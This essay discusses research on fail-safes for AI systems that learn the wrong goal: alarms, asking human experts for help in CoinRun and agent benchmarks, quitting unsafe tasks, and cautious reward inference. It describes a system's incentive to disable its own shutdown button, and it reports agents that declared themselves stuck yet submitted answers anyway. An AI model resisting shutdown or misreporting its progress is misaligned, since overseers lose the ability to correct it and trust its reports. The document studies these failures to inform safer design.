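Many alarms respond to poor performance. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a robot that learns when to call a human operator. It decides based on recent observations, including its movement and exploration progress, so it can respond to trends such as stagnation. This helps when a robot is stuck, but the CoinRun agent makes excellent progress while it leaves the coin behind, and gets stuck only at the end wall. An alarm for stagnation would therefore go off after the mistake.

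Trains can have a similar problem. Each car has valves at its ends for closing the pipe. If someone leaves one closed near the front of the train, the pipe behind it may keep its pressure when the driver brakes, and the brakes on most of the cars won't apply. This led to the wreck of the Federal Express on the Pennsylvania Railroad in 1953. The cars behind the closed valve had full air tanks, but their brakes didn't apply because the pressure in the pipe never fell.

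An alarm could instead track progress towards the intended goal, but the designers would then need a reliable way to measure that progress while the system was in use. Human observers won't necessarily notice a lack of progress, because skilled behaviour is easy to mistake for success.

### Where is it safe to stop?

A stationary train usually does little harm, although another train could hit it. An aircraft can't stop in mid-flight, so its designers rely on redundancy, such as several independent engines. A surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may leave the patient worse off than if it had never started.

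In surgery, the safe state may be for someone else to take over. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor who oversees AI surgeons and steps in when a case becomes tricky. This works only if the doctor is free. Suppose one doctor oversees 20 robots, each of which needs help 2% of the time, independently of the others. Two or more will need help at once about 6% of the time. If all 20 encounter the same unfamiliar situation, they will all need help together.

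Software agents often have an easier option, which is to quit and hand the task back. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks, such as moving money or controlling a smart lock, whose instructions left out something important. Another model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Telling the agents they could quit raised the average safety score by only 0.17. Telling them they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm, or needed more information to act safely, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by just 0.03. With the stricter instructions, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. The smallest Llama model never quit, and its safety score fell slightly.

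The tasks were deliberately hazardous, so the study doesn't show how much ordinary work the same instructions would interrupt. Quitting also doesn't reverse what the agent has already done, so an agent that quits after closing one account but before opening its replacement may have stopped at the worst moment. The instructions also rely on the agent to recognize harm. If the dam's controller rates a full reservoir highly, it may not recognize a full reservoir as a harm it needs to rule out.

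### When stopping conflicts with the goal

A capable system might interfere with its own safeguards if being stopped would prevent it from achieving its goal, whereas a burst brake hose does nothing to keep a train's fail-safe brakes from engaging. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a system's incentive to resist human override comes from whatever goal it has actually acquired, even if its designers specified a harmless one.

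Suppose that finishing a task is worth $V$ to the system, that stopping early is worth nothing, and that people will stop it with probability $p$. If disabling the stop button costs the system $c$, doing so pays whenever

$$pV>c .$$

The inequality doesn't depend on what the goal is, so even the goal of filling a reservoir could give a system a reason to prevent its own shutdown. But the system would act on that reason only if it planned ahead, had information about the button and had some way to reach it. The CoinRun agent can't reach a button because none of its moves affects anything outside the game. If a system might be able to, the stopping mechanism needs to be beyond its control.

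A fail-safe mechanism can also stop working without any resistance from the system if the training that produced the wrong goal left the system unable to recognize the problem, as in an experiment with CoinRun.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

Some designs are meant to intervene before anything has visibly gone wrong. One has the system detect unfamiliar inputs and ask a person, or a policy that people trust, what to do. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether this could correct the agent that runs past its coin.

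They trained a weak agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and an expert agent on levels with the coin in random places. The expert took the role of a human supervisor. They then ran the weak agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever an alarm went off, the expert chose the agent's action for that one step. The alarms were of two kinds:

- **Uncertainty about what to do.** The policy gives each possible action a probability. The alarm goes off when, for example, the highest of these probabilities falls below a threshold. The researchers tried five such measures.
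- **Unfamiliar observations.** A method called Deep SVDD learns to represent the training observations as points inside the smallest possible sphere. If a new observation lands far from the centre, it counts as unfamiliar. The researchers applied this to the raw image and, separately, to the agent's internal representation of the image, which they took from a late layer of its network.

The agent collected more coins with every kind of alarm than it did alone, which is easy to achieve when an expert makes some of the decisions. An agent that asked for help at random did significantly better than agents with uncertainty alarms, and about as well as agents with alarms for unfamiliar observations.

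The uncertain agent usually asked the expert for help at the wrong time, most often at the right-hand wall and rarely as it approached the coin. Suppose an agent will miss the coin unless the expert chooses at least one of the last five actions before reaching it. An agent that asks at random in 10% of steps has a $1-0.9^5\approx41\%$ chance of asking in time, while an agent that asks only at the wall has no chance, however often it asks.

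The uncertainty alarms also went off about as often on the new levels as they would have in training. A threshold that would have triggered an alarm in 20% of training steps triggered one in about 20% of steps on the new levels, so the agent's uncertainty gave little indication that the levels were unfamiliar.

### If the agent never learned about coins

In a level where the coin lies on a ledge halfway along, the coin's position may produce an unusual internal representation if the agent's network distinguishes coins from the background. In that case, the alarm goes off, the expert guides the agent onto the ledge, and the agent gets the coin.

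Now suppose that the network ignores coins, because in training the agent could earn every reward by running right. Let $x$ be an image of the ledge with the coin and $x'$ the same image without it. If $h$ is the agent's internal representation and $g$ is any rule that uses it to decide whether to ask for help, then

$$h(x)=h(x')\quad\Rightarrow\quad g(h(x))=g(h(x')).$$

No threshold can make this agent ask the expert for help because of the coin. It asks only after it has run on to the wall, where there is no coin and the level doesn't end. The expert might still lead it back in a game, but in an operation the damage might already be permanent by the time the system asks.

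To see how much room there was for improvement, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules for asking directly on the shifted levels. Designers usually couldn't do this in practice, but the rules' behaviour gave a clue about whether the real agent ignores coins. One rule used the raw image and the other used only the weak agent's internal representation. They asked for help at very different times:

| What the rule could use | Steps with a request, coin present | Steps with a request, coin absent |
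|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Weak agent's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both rules collected far more coins than the other methods, and more than the expert did alone. But the second rule succeeded apparently without detecting the coin. It tended to request help near ledges, where there were often coins, and the expert then found the best landing. If a coin were present in half of all steps, there would be a coin every time the first rule requested help, but only 31% of the times the second rule did.

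The researchers suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. Their evidence doesn't quite show this, because a rule can fail to use information that the internal state contains. But if they are right, the same training produced the wrong goal and disabled the alarm, so the design lacks the third part of a fail-safe.

An alarm that uses the raw image avoids this weakness, but it has to pick out the coin among everything else that varies between levels. Deep SVDD on raw images barely outperformed the uncertainty alarms, possibly because the coin takes up so few pixels. Varying the coin's position in training, as Langosco and colleagues did, would make the agent attend to coins, but it would also teach the agent to collect them, so it would no longer need an alarm for coins. The alarm would be most useful for a feature that nobody thought to vary, but the agent may have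 learned to ignore such a feature.

### Do other methods ask at better times?

A larger study, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including games and robot-arm tasks. It penalized the agent for each step the expert controlled. No method performed best in more than three environments, and asking the expert for help at random again worked surprisingly well. In 15 environments, rules trained with access to the raw observations did better than rules that used only the agent's internal information.

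These experiments mostly concern incompetence. Their version of CoinRun changes the difficulty of the levels but not the position of the coin. Before the real test, the researchers chose between rules for when to ask for help by using an agent trained on too few levels to simulate one in trouble. Such an agent lacks skill, so a rule that works well with it may not work with a skilled agent that has a wrong goal.

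Language models can ask in words, but they often don't. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information in each of 300 software and database tasks. Agents could ask a simulated person for what was missing, but they generally had to start work before they could discover the gaps. This table gives the share of tasks that each model completed in at least one of three attempts:

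| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, had to ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude noticed more often but didn't always act on it. In 45% of one category of its failures, it wrote that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

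Training can make an agent better at asking about gaps in its instructions. The researchers gave a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. It asked better questions and completed more tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on software tasks, and vice versa, so it had learned something fairly general about when to ask. But these tasks contain real gaps, while a system with a wrong goal may have complete instructions and no reason to think it has misunderstood them.

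### How long must a system keep asking?

A supervisor's time is expensive, so designers would like a system to ask for help less often as it learns. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that this isn't safe in general. In the worst case, an agent either keeps asking for help at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the supervisor could always avoid one.

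They also prove a more hopeful result for cases where the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent can then become almost as good as its mentor at avoiding catastrophe while its rate of asking falls towards zero. The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some mistakes are permanent.

Both results assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action there, then for some constant $L$,

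$$|\mu(x,\pi(x))-\mu(x,\pi(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\| .$$

The agent asks for help when a situation is too far from those it already knows. The CoinRun problem can recur if the measure of distance ignores coins, because a ledge with a coin and the same ledge without one are then at distance zero. The assumption then requires the mentor's action for the empty ledge to be just as good when there is a coin on it, which is false if the coin is what matters. In that case, the guarantee no longer holds, and the agent has no reason to ask for help.

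Learning may also take a very long time. In the 2025 paper, the agent's total shortfall compared with its mentor over $T$ steps grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ at worst, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Halving the bound on the average shortfall per step takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten. A real system might learn much faster than these worst-case limits.

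### Caution when several goals fit

A system can also protect against a wrong goal by not committing to any single one of the goals that fit its training. This restrains it mainly where those goals would lead to different actions, whereas quantilizers and early stopping limit how hard a system pursues its proxy in general.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, give the example of Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. She doesn't mention lava because there is none where she tests the robot. A robot that takes her reward literally may later drive straight into some. Theirs treats the reward as evidence of what she wants, and asks which true rewards would have made her choice sensible in the place where she tested it. If $w$ is a candidate set of weights for the types of terrain and $\tilde w$ is the set Alice wrote,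 then

$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\propto\frac{e^{\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ records how much of each terrain the robot crosses in training when it follows Alice's reward, $\beta$ reflects how good she is at writing rewards, and $Z(w)$ is a correction that also depends only on the training environment. The lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero, so the weight on lava drops out. Alice's reward therefore gives no evidence about whether lava is harmless or terrible, and a cautious robot goes around it. In simulations, the robot avoided lava even when it had no label for lava and had to rely on raw sensor readings.

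One simple way to make a robot cautious is to score each plan by its average reward minus the variance of that reward. This worked best among the methods tried in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023). Suppose there is a 90% chance that lava is harmless. A short route across it earns 10 points if the lava is harmless and −10 if it isn't, while a detour earns 5 either way. The short route has an average of 8 and a variance of 36, so it scores −28 against the detour's 5, and the robot takes the detour. Nine times out of ten, the robot earns 5 points less than it would have by crossing. The paper also found that robots took very safe routes, with much smaller rewards, while they were still unsure of the true reward. The rule also depends on the units. If all the rewards were a hundred times smaller, the short route would score 0.0764 and the detour 0.05, so the robot would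 cross the lava.

Armstrong and colleagues tested a cautious agent in CoinRun. The agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without any reward, and compared them with its training levels. It then generated two candidate goals that both fitted its training, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A "prudent" version that maximized the average of the two goals got the coin in 65.42% of new levels, about halfway between the standard agent (59.13%) and the version trained only to get the coin (71.70%). To train the coin-only version, a person had to pick the right goal from one image of each.

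An agent in the coin game can pursue both goals in the same level, but the dam's controller can't fill the reservoir and also leave room for floodwater. Averaging the two goals might produce a water level that serves neither purpose well. The controller could ask the town which goal it prefers, but it would first have to come up with both. Armstrong and colleagues' agent could come up with both goals because it had already seen levels with the coin in new places. A controller that had seen only dry years might never ask about floods.
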